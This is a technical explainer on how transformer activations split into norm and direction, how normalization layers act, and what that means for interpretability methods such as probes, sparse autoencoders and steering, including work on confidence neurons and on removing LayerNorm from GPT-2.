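# Transformer activations as points on a sphere: norms, directions and what they mean for interpretability

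## Norms, directions and the statistics of directions

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. This list, called the token's activation, changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. An activation is a vector, so it has a length, called its norm, and a direction. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, have mostly used Euclidean tools such as straight-line distances, inner products and sums. But a transformer rescales an activation to a fixed size before each step of computation, which removes most of the norm's effect on that step. Some researchers therefore treat activations as points on a sphere and measure the angles between them instead.

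### The residual stream and its normalization layers

Each layer of a transformer contains two sublayers: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Neither one overwrites the activation. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there, so at any depth a token's activation is a running sum of its starting vector and every sublayer output so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, write it out in full, with $a^i$ for the attention outputs and $m^i$ for the feed-forward outputs:

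$$h^{l} = h^{0} + \sum_{i \le l} a^i + \sum_{i \le l} m^i$$

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so its last activation is a sum of 65 vectors.

The normalization layer sits on the branch that leads into a sublayer. With $f$ for the sublayer, the update is

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

The sublayer receives a rescaled copy of $x$, while $x$ itself carries on at full length. This arrangement, Pre-LN, has not always been the usual one. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, describe how early transformers normalized the sum after each addition (Post-LN) and how Pre-LN then became the standard because it performed better. A few recent models, among them Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also normalize the sublayer's output before adding it, which gives $x + \mathrm{Norm}(f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$. In both of the newer designs the residual stream stays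 unnormalized until the very end, where one last normalization layer acts just before the model turns the activation into predictions. A researcher who records activations from the residual stream therefore collects norms that no sublayer ever receives directly. (The norm still has an indirect effect, since adding a given output turns a long $x$ less than a short one.)

Two normalization layers are in common use. The simpler is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced:

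$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $g$ is the gain, a vector of multipliers learned in training, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The root mean square of a vector is its norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the formula equals $\sqrt{d}\,(x/\|x\|) \odot g$. Multiplying $x$ by any positive number therefore leaves the output unchanged. Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the root to avoid division by zero, so this invariance is not quite exact. The code printed in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

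LayerNorm, the older of the two, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and it usually adds a learned bias $\beta$ at the end:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ the mean and variance of the $d$ coordinates of $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ the vector of all ones. Gupta and colleagues give the geometric version. Subtracting the mean removes the part of $x$ that lies along $\mathbf{1}$; dividing by the standard deviation then scales whatever remains to length $\sqrt{d}$.

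Zhang and Sennrich left mean subtraction out of RMSNorm because they suspected it did little, and their models performed about as well with running times 7 to 64 percent lower. Gupta and colleagues later ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that there was usually almost nothing to subtract. In Llama-3-8B, the activations were at 90 degrees to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$, give or take 0.15 degrees, before any subtraction. GPT-2 XL was the exception, at 101 degrees on average. Angles near 90 degrees are not very surprising, since almost any vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a direction picked in advance, but they mean that LayerNorm and RMSNorm do nearly the same thing to an activation in most of these models.

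Normalization layers project each activation vector onto a sphere. Before the gain is applied, every output has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for Llama-3-8B. The gain then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Kan and colleagues state this as a lemma that every LayerNorm output $z$ satisfies $(z-\beta)^\top \Gamma^{-2} (z-\beta) = d$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, adds that the mean subtraction confines the outputs to a flat slice of the ellipsoid, with one dimension fewer, and that $\varepsilon$ leaves them slightly inside its surface.

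The gain is the same for every token, so it cannot restore the norm that the division removed, but it does change directions. Gupta and colleagues found that the average angle between an activation and its normalized version ranged from 11 to 53 degrees across models. In the two Llama models, the averages ranged from 17 to 25 degrees, and only the gain can account for this because RMSNorm has no mean subtraction or bias. The angle between two activations in the residual stream therefore generally differs from the angle between the vectors that a sublayer receives, so a round sphere is an approximation even where the norm has no effect.

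### Three ways to compare two activations

Any nonzero vector $x$ splits into a norm $r = \|x\|$ and a direction $u = x/\|x\|$, with $x = ru$. The direction has length one, so it is a point on the unit sphere.

In two dimensions, the vector $a = (3, 4)$ has norm 5 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, about 53 degrees above the horizontal axis. The vector $b = (6, 8)$ has norm 10 and the same direction. The vector $c = (4, 3)$ has the same norm as $a$ but points at about 37 degrees. RMSNorm with all gains equal to one maps both $a$ and $b$ to $(0.85, 1.13)$, so later layers cannot distinguish them from this output alone. With gains of 1.5 and 1, the output becomes $(1.27, 1.13)$, at about 42 degrees, so the gains rotate the vector by about 11 degrees.

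For two activation vectors $x$ and $y$, Euclidean distance is $\|x-y\|$, the inner product is $x \cdot y = \sum_i x_i y_i$, and cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both norms. The three measures rank the similarity of activation vectors differently.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Inner product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 5.00 | 50 | 1.00 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1.41 | 24 | 0.96 |
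| $b$ and $c$ | 5.39 | 48 | 0.96 |

Vector $a$ is closer to $c$ than to $b$ by distance, but it points in the same direction as $b$, so the cosine similarity of $a$ and $b$ is 1. The inner product equals the two norms times the cosine, so a long vector can outscore a better-aligned one. Suppose a researcher wants to detect the direction of $c$ and scores each vector by its inner product with $(0.8, 0.6)$. Then $c$ scores 5, although it is perfectly aligned, while $b$ is 16 degrees off and scores 9.6 because it is twice as long.

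Straight-line distance and angle can disagree about which vector is nearest only when the vectors' norms differ. For unit vectors $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the nearest neighbour by distance is also the nearest by angle. *Directional Statistics-based Deep Metric Learning for Image Classification and Retrieval* (Zhe, Chen and Yan, 2018), an early attempt to bring spherical statistics into deep learning, motivates its method by arguing that Euclidean distance is no longer accurate on a sphere. Yet it later derives this same identity and uses it to justify an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier.

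Real activations show the difference. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, followed activations through six language models and compared each with the final activation that its own computation would reach. If the current norm is $r$ and the final norm is $R$, the squared distance between them, in units of $R^2$, is

$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^2 + 1 - 2\,\frac{r}{R}\cos\theta$$

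If the cosine rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while $r/R$ rises in proportion from 0.2 to 0.8, the distance stays at exactly 1 even though the activation turns about 18° toward its destination. This kind of plateau has been observed in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, where alignment improved while Euclidean distance barely changed.

The cosine is not the right measure by default. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, an introduction for general readers, gives the example of a weak and a strong response to a medical treatment. Both may show the same relative pattern across measurements, and dividing by the norm would then remove the difference in strength, which is what a doctor cares about.

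### Statistics on a sphere

Statisticians developed the theory of directions long before transformers existed. Mardia (2024), in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, dates the field to a 1953 paper in which Ronald Fisher analysed the magnetism of Icelandic lava flows. Ordinary statistics had worked for astronomers and surveyors because their measurement errors were so small that the relevant patch of the sphere was practically flat, but the directions in the lava were too scattered for that approximation.

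The arithmetic mean of a set of angles can give the wrong direction. The mean of 1 degree and 359 degrees is 180 degrees, which is due south, although both bearings are almost due north. Kulkarni finds the same problem in 24 hourly wind directions from JFK Airport. Their arithmetic mean is 232.5 degrees with north written as 360 and 82.5 degrees with north written as 0, but the correct mean direction is 6.3 degrees.

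We can find the mean direction of a set of activations the same way as for compass bearings, by representing each direction as a unit vector, averaging the unit vectors and taking the direction of the result. An ordinary average of the activations would give long vectors more weight. For example, if nine vectors of length 1 point east and one of length 100 points north, their ordinary mean points 85 degrees away from east, while the mean of their unit vectors points only 6 degrees away. Transformers produce outliers on this scale. Gupta and colleagues found an average norm of about 12 in Llama-3-8B and a maximum of 549.

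An average of unit vectors is generally not a unit vector. The directions of $a$ and $c$ average to $(0.7, 0.7)$, which points at 45 degrees, as it should, but has length 0.99. That length is the mean resultant length,

$$\bar{R} = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \right\|$$

and it measures how well the directions agree. It is 1 when all of them coincide and 0 when they cancel. Two exactly opposite vectors cancel, and then there is no mean direction at all, which is the honest answer. The usual measure of spread on a circle is $1 - \bar{R}$. Ordinary variance adds nothing here: summed over all coordinates, the variance of a set of unit vectors is exactly $1 - \bar{R}^2$, so it can never exceed 1 however widely they scatter. Neither number describes shape. Two tight clusters at opposite poles give $\bar{R}$ near 0, and so does an even spread over the whole sphere.

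For that one needs a probability distribution. The standard choice is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density at a direction $u$ is

$$p(u) = C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot u}, \qquad \frac{1}{C_d(\kappa)} = I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)\;\kappa^{1-d/2}\,(2\pi)^{d/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa \ge 0$ is the concentration, and $I$ is a modified Bessel function, there only to make the total probability one. The product $\mu \cdot u$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the mean, so the density depends on that angle and nothing else. It falls off equally fast on every side, in circular rings around $\mu$. At $\kappa = 0$ it is uniform over the sphere, and as $\kappa$ grows it shrinks toward a point.

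One can reach this density from the familiar normal distribution. Take a round Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ in every direction, and keep only the points that have length exactly 1. On those points the exponent $-\|x-m\|^2/2s^2$ equals $m \cdot x / s^2$ plus a constant, which is the von Mises–Fisher form with $\kappa = \|m\|/s^2$. The size of $\kappa$ means little without the dimension. On a circle, $\kappa = 5$ gives a tight bunch with $\bar{R}$ of about 0.89. In 4,096 dimensions it gives an $\bar{R}$ of about 0.001, which is close to uniform. (Estimating $\kappa$ from data in so many dimensions takes numerical approximations.)

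The symmetry is also the weakness. A cloud of activations that spreads widely along a few axes and hardly at all along the others has no good description in terms of one $\kappa$. A mixture gets around this by adding up several von Mises–Fisher components, each with its own weight, mean direction and, if wanted, concentration:

$$p(u) = \sum_{j} \pi_j\, C_d(\kappa_j)\, e^{\kappa_j\, \mu_j \cdot u}$$

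*Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (Sra, 2016) reviews how the von Mises-Fisher distribution is used to cluster documents and gene-expression data. It also shows that spherical k-means, a common method that assigns each vector to the cluster centre with the highest cosine, is the limit of a mixture of these distributions when all components have equal weight and their shared concentration grows without bound.

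The projected normal distribution handles stretched clouds more directly. Draw $x$ from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then divide $x$ by its norm. The density of the resulting direction collects all the probability along the ray through $u$:

$$p(u) = \int_0^\infty r^{d-1}\, \mathcal{N}(ru;\, m, \Sigma)\, dr$$

*Projected Normal Distribution* (2025) gives the closed form, which replaces the integral with a short recursion over dimensions. *Modeling Random Directions in 2D Simplex Data* (2021) contrasts the von Mises–Fisher construction, which discards every Gaussian draw that is not already of length 1, with the projected normal, which keeps every draw and rescales it. When $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the projected normal, like the von Mises–Fisher, has one peak and is symmetric about the direction of $m$. A general $\Sigma$ can make it lopsided or give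 it two peaks, as *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Directional-Linear Data* (2022) points out. This flexibility requires a covariance matrix, which has millions of entries at the width of Llama-3-8B unless one simplifies it.

### Where the usual tools use the norm

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, ideally with each direction standing for one recognizable concept. In the standard design, an encoder scores the activation against every dictionary entry, a selection rule sets most scores to zero, and a decoder adds up the remaining directions, weighted by their scores. The encoder subtracts a learned centre from the activation and computes each score as an inner product, so the score grows with the norm. The training objective, the squared distance between the activation and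 its reconstruction, also depends on the norm. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained SAEs with 65,536 dictionary entries, about 80 of them active per token.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to find out whether they contain certain information, such as whether a review is favourable. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + t$ for a learned vector $w$ and offset $t$, and predicts yes if the result is positive. Because the inner product $w \cdot x$ depends on the length of $x$ as well as its direction, a longer activation can cross the threshold without being better aligned with $w$.

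Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. In the common additive form, a researcher collects activations on examples with and without some property, takes the difference of the two means, scales it to a unit vector $s$, and adds a multiple of it to an activation $x$, giving $y = x + \alpha s$. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that this changes both the activation's norm and its cosine with $s$, which they call the concept score. The same addition can affect different activations by different amounts, as the earlier vectors $a$ and $b$ show. Let $s = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 5$. Both vectors start with a concept score of 0.6, but the addition moves $a$ to $(8, 4)$, with a score of 0.89, and $b$ to $(11, 8)$, with a score of 0.81. It also raises the norm of $a$ from 5 to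 8.9. Rotation steering would turn $a$ to the same score and leave its norm at 5.

### What the spherical treatment assumes

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) bases its steering method on the claim that norms in the residual stream "concentrate tightly across inputs at a fixed layer". The method therefore moves activations along the surface of a sphere and then restores each one's original norm.

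To test whether activations lie near a sphere, one can compare the spread of their norms at a given layer with the average norm. The result may vary with the model, the layer and the token. Whether direction carries the information is a separate question. Norms could differ tenfold between tokens and still be useless for telling a favourable review from a hostile one. In that case it would be right to divide them out, even though the activations do not lie near a sphere.

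Concentrated norms partly weaken the case that angular tools work better, because if all activations at a layer had the same norm, an inner product with a fixed direction would rank them exactly as the cosine does. Angular scores can help most where norms vary a lot and the variation is irrelevant to the task. In steering, even if a concept depends only on direction, the norm might affect something else, such as how fluent the output is. A rotation that holds the norm fixed could then do worse than an intervention that lets it grow.

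## What normalization discards and how the norm still acts

An activation's norm cannot change the next sublayer's output, but it affects how strongly later sublayers can change the activation's direction. Whether a method can safely ignore the norm depends on this later effect.

### Rescaling the input of a sublayer

RMSNorm maps an activation $x$ and its rescaled version $cx$ to the same output for any positive factor $c$, so the sublayer $f$ produces the same result for both:

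$$f(\mathrm{Norm}(cx)) = f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

LayerNorm has the same property, because the mean and the standard deviation of the coordinates both grow by the factor $c$.

The equation is exact only when the small constant $\varepsilon$ is zero. With $\varepsilon$ included and all gains equal to one, the output of RMSNorm has length

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + d\,\varepsilon}}$$

instead of $\sqrt{d}$. Riechers derives the corresponding expression for LayerNorm and gives $10^{-5}$ as the default value of $\varepsilon$ in PyTorch, a standard software library. With that value and the width of Llama-3-8B, an activation of norm 12, which is about average for that model, comes out 0.014 percent too short. An activation of norm 1 comes out 2 percent too short, and one of norm 0.2 about 30 percent. Rescaling therefore has a noticeable effect only on activations that are already close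 to zero.

LayerNorm discards the mean of the coordinates as well as the norm, so its output can stay the same even when the direction of its input changes. For example, LayerNorm without gain and bias turns the vector $(1, 2, 3, 6)$, whose mean is 3, into $(-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60)$. The vector $(2, 4, 6, 12)$ has the same direction and gives the same output. But $(11, 12, 13, 16)$, which is the first vector with 10 added to every coordinate, also gives this output, although it points 24 degrees away from the first. The relevant directions for a LayerNorm model are therefore those that remain after mean subtraction. In most models, subtracting the mean barely changes an activation's direction, since activations have almost no component along the all-ones vector.

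Naihin and Stambler suggest that mean subtraction may let some information about the norm reach the sublayers. This would help explain why scoring by angle lost its advantage in the deep layers of the LayerNorm models they tested, but they leave the question open. Even with mean subtraction, $x$ and $cx$ produce the same output, so the information would have to come from a correlation between norm and direction across tokens.

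### The norm sets the size of later turns

Suppose two states point in the same direction but have norms of 100 and 400. After normalization, the sublayer receives the same input for both, so it adds the same vector. If that vector has norm 10 and is at right angles to the states, it turns the smaller state by $\arctan(10/100)$, or 5.7 degrees, and the larger one by only 1.4 degrees.

Updates are not always perpendicular. If an update of size $u$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with a state of norm $r$, the state turns by an angle $\theta$ with

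$$\tan\theta = \frac{u\sin\varphi}{r + u\cos\varphi}$$

An update of size 10 at 45 degrees to a state of norm 100 turns the state by 3.8 degrees. An update that points along the state lengthens it without turning it, so every later update turns it less.

The effect on the rest of the model follows from rewriting the sum:

$$cx + f(\mathrm{Norm}(cx)) = c\left(x + \tfrac{1}{c}\,f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\right)$$

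The next normalization layer removes the factor $c$ in front, leaving the original state plus the update divided by $c$. Every later update is divided by $c$ in the same way. Multiplying one token's activation by 4 in the middle of a model therefore has the same effect as dividing everything that later sublayers add to that token by 4. Rescaling the whole state after the last sublayer has no effect, because no updates remain to be weakened.

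Norms usually grow with depth, and training can compensate by giving later sublayers larger weights, so that their outputs grow too. But the weights are the same for every token, so they cannot correct for differences in norm between tokens at the same layer.

One can also design a transformer in which the norm never changes. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, study models that remove the part of each update that lies along the state, then rotate the state toward the rest. Each token keeps the norm it started with. The angle of rotation depends on the ratio $\beta = \alpha\|z\|/\|h\|$, where $h$ is the state, $z$ is the perpendicular part of the update and $\alpha$ is a step size that each layer learns. Their family of rules is

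$$\theta = p\,\arctan(\beta/p)$$

For $p = 1$, this gives the angle that ordinary addition would produce with the same perpendicular update. For very large $p$, the angle is $\beta$ in radians, the rule used in an earlier method, GeoNorm. The choice of $p$ hardly matters for small updates. The two rules give 5.71 and 5.73 degrees at $\beta = 0.1$, but 63 and 115 degrees at $\beta = 2$.

In tests on nanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 36 layers on as many as 6.55 billion tokens. At 24 and 36 layers, the norm-preserving models reached lower validation losses than the standard Pre-LN design, so a transformer at this scale does not need a norm that changes with depth. It still needs some control over how far each update turns the activation, which the learned step size can provide in these models.

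### Exchanging directions and norms between tokens

These calculations show how the norm can act in principle. Naihin and Stambler tested how much it matters in a trained model, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. At each of three layers (9, 18 and 27), they drew 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts and split each activation into its norm and its direction. They then replaced one token's direction with the other's while keeping the norm, or replaced the norm while keeping the direction, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

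Exchanging directions changed the output 219 times as much as exchanging norms. The ratio grew with depth, from 87 to 2,560 across the three layers, so the figure of 219 appears to be for layer 18, where they ran their main experiments. The equation above predicts this growth, because few updates remain near the end of the model for a changed norm to weaken or strengthen.

The figure of 219 reflects the size of the changes as much as the model's sensitivity to them. Two random tokens can have very different directions but similar norms, and exchanging similar norms changes very little. In a second test in the same appendix, Naihin and Stambler made larger changes to the norm, multiplying it by factors between 0.5 and 5, and compared the effect with that of replacing the direction with a random one. Changing the direction had only 2.2 times the effect of changing the norm at layer 9, 3.5 times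 at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original, so it removes nearly everything the activation contained, yet at layer 9 changing the norm alone had almost half as much effect.

The reported ratio for patching norms and directions at layer 18 is about 10, far below 219. All the experiments show that direction matters more than norm and that the gap grows with depth, but the ratio varies between them. They cover only one model, which uses RMSNorm.

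### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

After the last sublayer, rescaling the whole state has no effect, but lengthening one part of it does. The final normalization layer passes its output to the unembedding matrix, which computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. With two candidate tokens, the one whose logit is higher by 2 has probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 percent.

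Some directions in the residual stream barely affect the logits. Suppose the state has norm $r$ and is perpendicular to these directions, and the last feed-forward block adds a vector of norm $r$ that lies entirely within them. The new norm is $\sqrt{2}\,r$, so the final normalization divides by a number 1.41 times as large, and every logit shrinks to 0.71 of its former size. (LayerNorm's bias, if there is one, adds a fixed amount to each logit that does not shrink.) If there are two candidates whose logits differ by 2, the gap falls to 1.41 and the leading candidate's probability falls from 88 to 80 percent, but their ranking stays the same.

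*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that trained models contain neurons that work this way. A neuron here is one unit inside a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 whose output vectors were unusually long but had almost no effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training usually penalizes large weights, so weights that do nothing should shrink.

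To find out where these vectors pointed, Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them. The response dropped almost to zero after about the 755th direction. The puzzling neurons wrote almost entirely to the remaining dozen or so directions.

They then tested whether the neurons acted through the final normalization. They fixed a neuron's activity at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the normalization recomputed as usual and once with its denominator held at the original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six of the puzzling neurons, the effect was much smaller with the denominator held fixed, and in some cases only a small fraction remained. Such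 neurons are now called entropy neurons or confidence neurons (entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). Stolfo and colleagues found them in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

One such neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially important for repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, which made the second copy of each easy to predict. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activity in the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second fell by up to 70 percent. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity in the second copy close to its level in the first, which shows that these heads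 help to activate it.

Confidence neurons are compatible with the spherical treatment because they change the state's direction on the full sphere as well as increasing its norm. In the example above, the state turns by 45 degrees toward directions that barely affect the logits, so a cosine computed over all 768 coordinates registers the neuron's effect. Stretching the whole state by 1.41 would have increased the norm by the same amount without changing the logits. The neuron's effect looks like a pure change of norm only if the coordinates with little influence on the output have already been dropped.

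*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with further-trained versions, which are known to differ from them in confidence. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both and had similar weights, so they could not explain the difference. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons was more likely than ablating random sets of neurons to change whether the model relied on the prompt or on its training. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor cannot change which token ranks first, so if the models always chose the top-ranked token, part of this effect must have come from the neurons' small direct influence on the logits.

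### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Confidence neurons depend on a division that adjusts to each token. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed this adjustment by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, the average over many tokens. The layer then becomes a linear operation plus a fixed offset, which can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The norm then does affect the sublayers' input, since doubling the activation doubles the part of the input that depends on it.

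Replacing every normalization layer at once destroyed the model's performance, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. This took 300 training steps in total for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also penalized differences between tokens' standard deviations just before the final normalization.

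The finished models performed almost as well as controls that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm. For GPT-2 XL, the loss on held-out web text rose from 2.480 to 2.505. Longer training did not close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", but their GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm did much worse on average on The Pile, a more varied collection of text. Its average loss there was 130, against 2.47 for the control. A very small number of sequences caused this, and the median loss was close to that of the original model. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed sequences containing tokens, such as control characters, that never occur in the web text used for training.

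Removing LayerNorm also changed the norms. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the norm of the first token in a text jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the version without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty encouraged this, but the same change appeared in experiments without it. If all tokens have the same standard deviation, dividing each token by its own standard deviation is the same as dividing by a constant. The model can therefore work without the projection onto a sphere partly because its activations have moved closer to a sphere.

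Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution, a common interpretability method, exact. The final state is the sum of the outputs of all the model's components, and the method assigns each component its share of a logit while treating the scale of the final normalization as fixed. Suppose the final state is $(3, 4)$, normalization scales it to length one, and a certain logit equals the first coordinate of the result. The logit is then 0.6. The method assigns zero to a component that contributed $(0, 4)$, because it added nothing to the first coordinate. But without this component the state would be $(3, 0)$, which normalizes to $(1, 0)$, and the logit would be 1. The component lowered the logit by 0.4 solely by increasing the norm, as a confidence neuron does.

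Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. On average, direct attribution missed the true effect by 49 percent of its typical size. The error was 58 percent in the control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. The zero follows from the algebra, so the 49 percent is more informative. It measures how much a researcher can get wrong in an ordinary model by ignoring the normalization layer's response.

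Attribution patching, a related method, uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the method's error, but the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. The error more likely comes from the transformer's other nonlinear parts.

In the model without LayerNorm, the confidence neurons stopped working, as the account by Stolfo and colleagues predicts. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons in all versions of GPT-2 Medium. Fixing their activity at the average increased the loss in the original model, but had a much weaker effect in the control and none in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy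 less well. The loss of three neurons probably does not explain all of this, and Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too. Because the entropy comparison is with the original model, not the control, some of the difference may come from the extra training.

### Why the final normalization is different

Later work distinguishes the normalization layers inside the model from the one before the output. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually replace all the selected layers together, mixing each one with a fixed rescaling whose share rises from zero to one during training. They removed the internal layers with little difficulty. They also show why removing the final layer made training less stable.

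With a final normalization layer, stretching the last state leaves the logits unchanged. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the last state $h$ therefore has no component along $h$:

$$\nabla_h \ell \cdot h = 0$$

With a final normalization layer, the loss does not depend directly on the length of the last state. Without that layer, the logits grow in proportion to the norm, so once the correct token is in the lead, the model can reduce its loss by lengthening the state. If only two tokens compete, doubling the norm turns a logit lead of 2 into a lead of 4 and raises the probability of the correct token from 88 to 98 percent without changing the direction. Kanavalau and colleagues observed this growth in small models trained on children's stories and suppressed most of it with a penalty that kept the scale of the last state near a fixed target.

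In a model without final normalization, the norm of the last state directly controls confidence, so a spherical method that discarded the norm would lose part of the prediction. In an ordinary transformer, only the relative sizes of the state's parts can control confidence, and the state's direction captures these.

Kanavalau and colleagues applied their method to the same GPT-2 models, with similar losses on held-out web text:

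| GPT-2 model | LayerNorm kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the final layer removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The difference was bigger on The Pile, where GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.53 with the final LayerNorm and 2.65 without it, compared with 130 for the earlier version. The extreme losses therefore came from the earlier procedure, and removing LayerNorm does not inevitably cause them. A fixed target for the scale may have helped, since the penalty Baroni and colleagues used only made tokens similar in scale to one another and let their common scale drift.

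*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes removing all 25 normalization layers from a model about the size of GPT-2 Small, as part of an effort to make a network's computations checkable by an automated solver. The loss rose by only 0.0087, less than with either method on GPT-2 Small. The comparison somewhat favors the model without normalization, because it had 5,000 more training steps than the model it came from.

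The models in these removal experiments have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Kanavalau and colleagues note that they did not test the extreme activations found in large modern models. In Llama-3-8B, the largest norm is about 45 times the average. A constant divisor would pass that whole difference to the next sublayer, so a larger model's norms might have to change much more than GPT-2's did before the model could work without normalization.

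## Norm growth from layer to layer, and whether activations lie on a sphere

Norms grow with depth in most models, so any sphere would have a different radius at each layer. If norms also differ widely between tokens at the same layer, the activations there do not lie on a sphere. How much norms vary within a layer depends on the model and on which tokens one counts.

### Exponential growth in GPT-2 XL

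In 2023 two interpretability researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and plotted the activation norms at each of its 48 layers. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm of a typical token grew by about 4.5 percent per layer, or 4.9-fold in total. These figures exclude the first position in the text, where the norm grew much faster at first. Most other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth. The norm grew even faster in two of the smallest models, while in some EleutherAI models it fell in the last two layers.

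This growth is puzzling because normalization gives each sublayer an input of the same size, however long the residual stream vector has become. Exponential growth usually comes from feedback, with each output proportional to its input. The weights of later layers may produce larger outputs, or deeper activations might contain more features, and that mix could make the output larger even though the input size is fixed.

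The weights explain at least part of the growth. In the attention blocks, the matrices that determine the output grew at about the same rate as the output. When the feed-forward blocks were given random vectors of a fixed size, their outputs grew at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. But the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real activations, and no single weight matrix in the feed-forward blocks grew fast enough to explain this growth. From layer 5 to about layer 20, the share of active neurons rose exponentially instead.

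Their favoured explanation, which they called a guess, was that a model can overshadow old information more easily than it can cancel it. Suppose a feature accounts for a twentieth of an activation's length. To cancel it, a sublayer must subtract a vector of length 5 if the norm is 100, but of length 20 if the norm is 400. The sublayer's normalized input is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which length is needed. Writing new information at a slightly larger scale in each layer avoids this problem. If the norm grows by 4.5 percent per layer, an old feature's share of it falls by almost three quarters in 30 layers.

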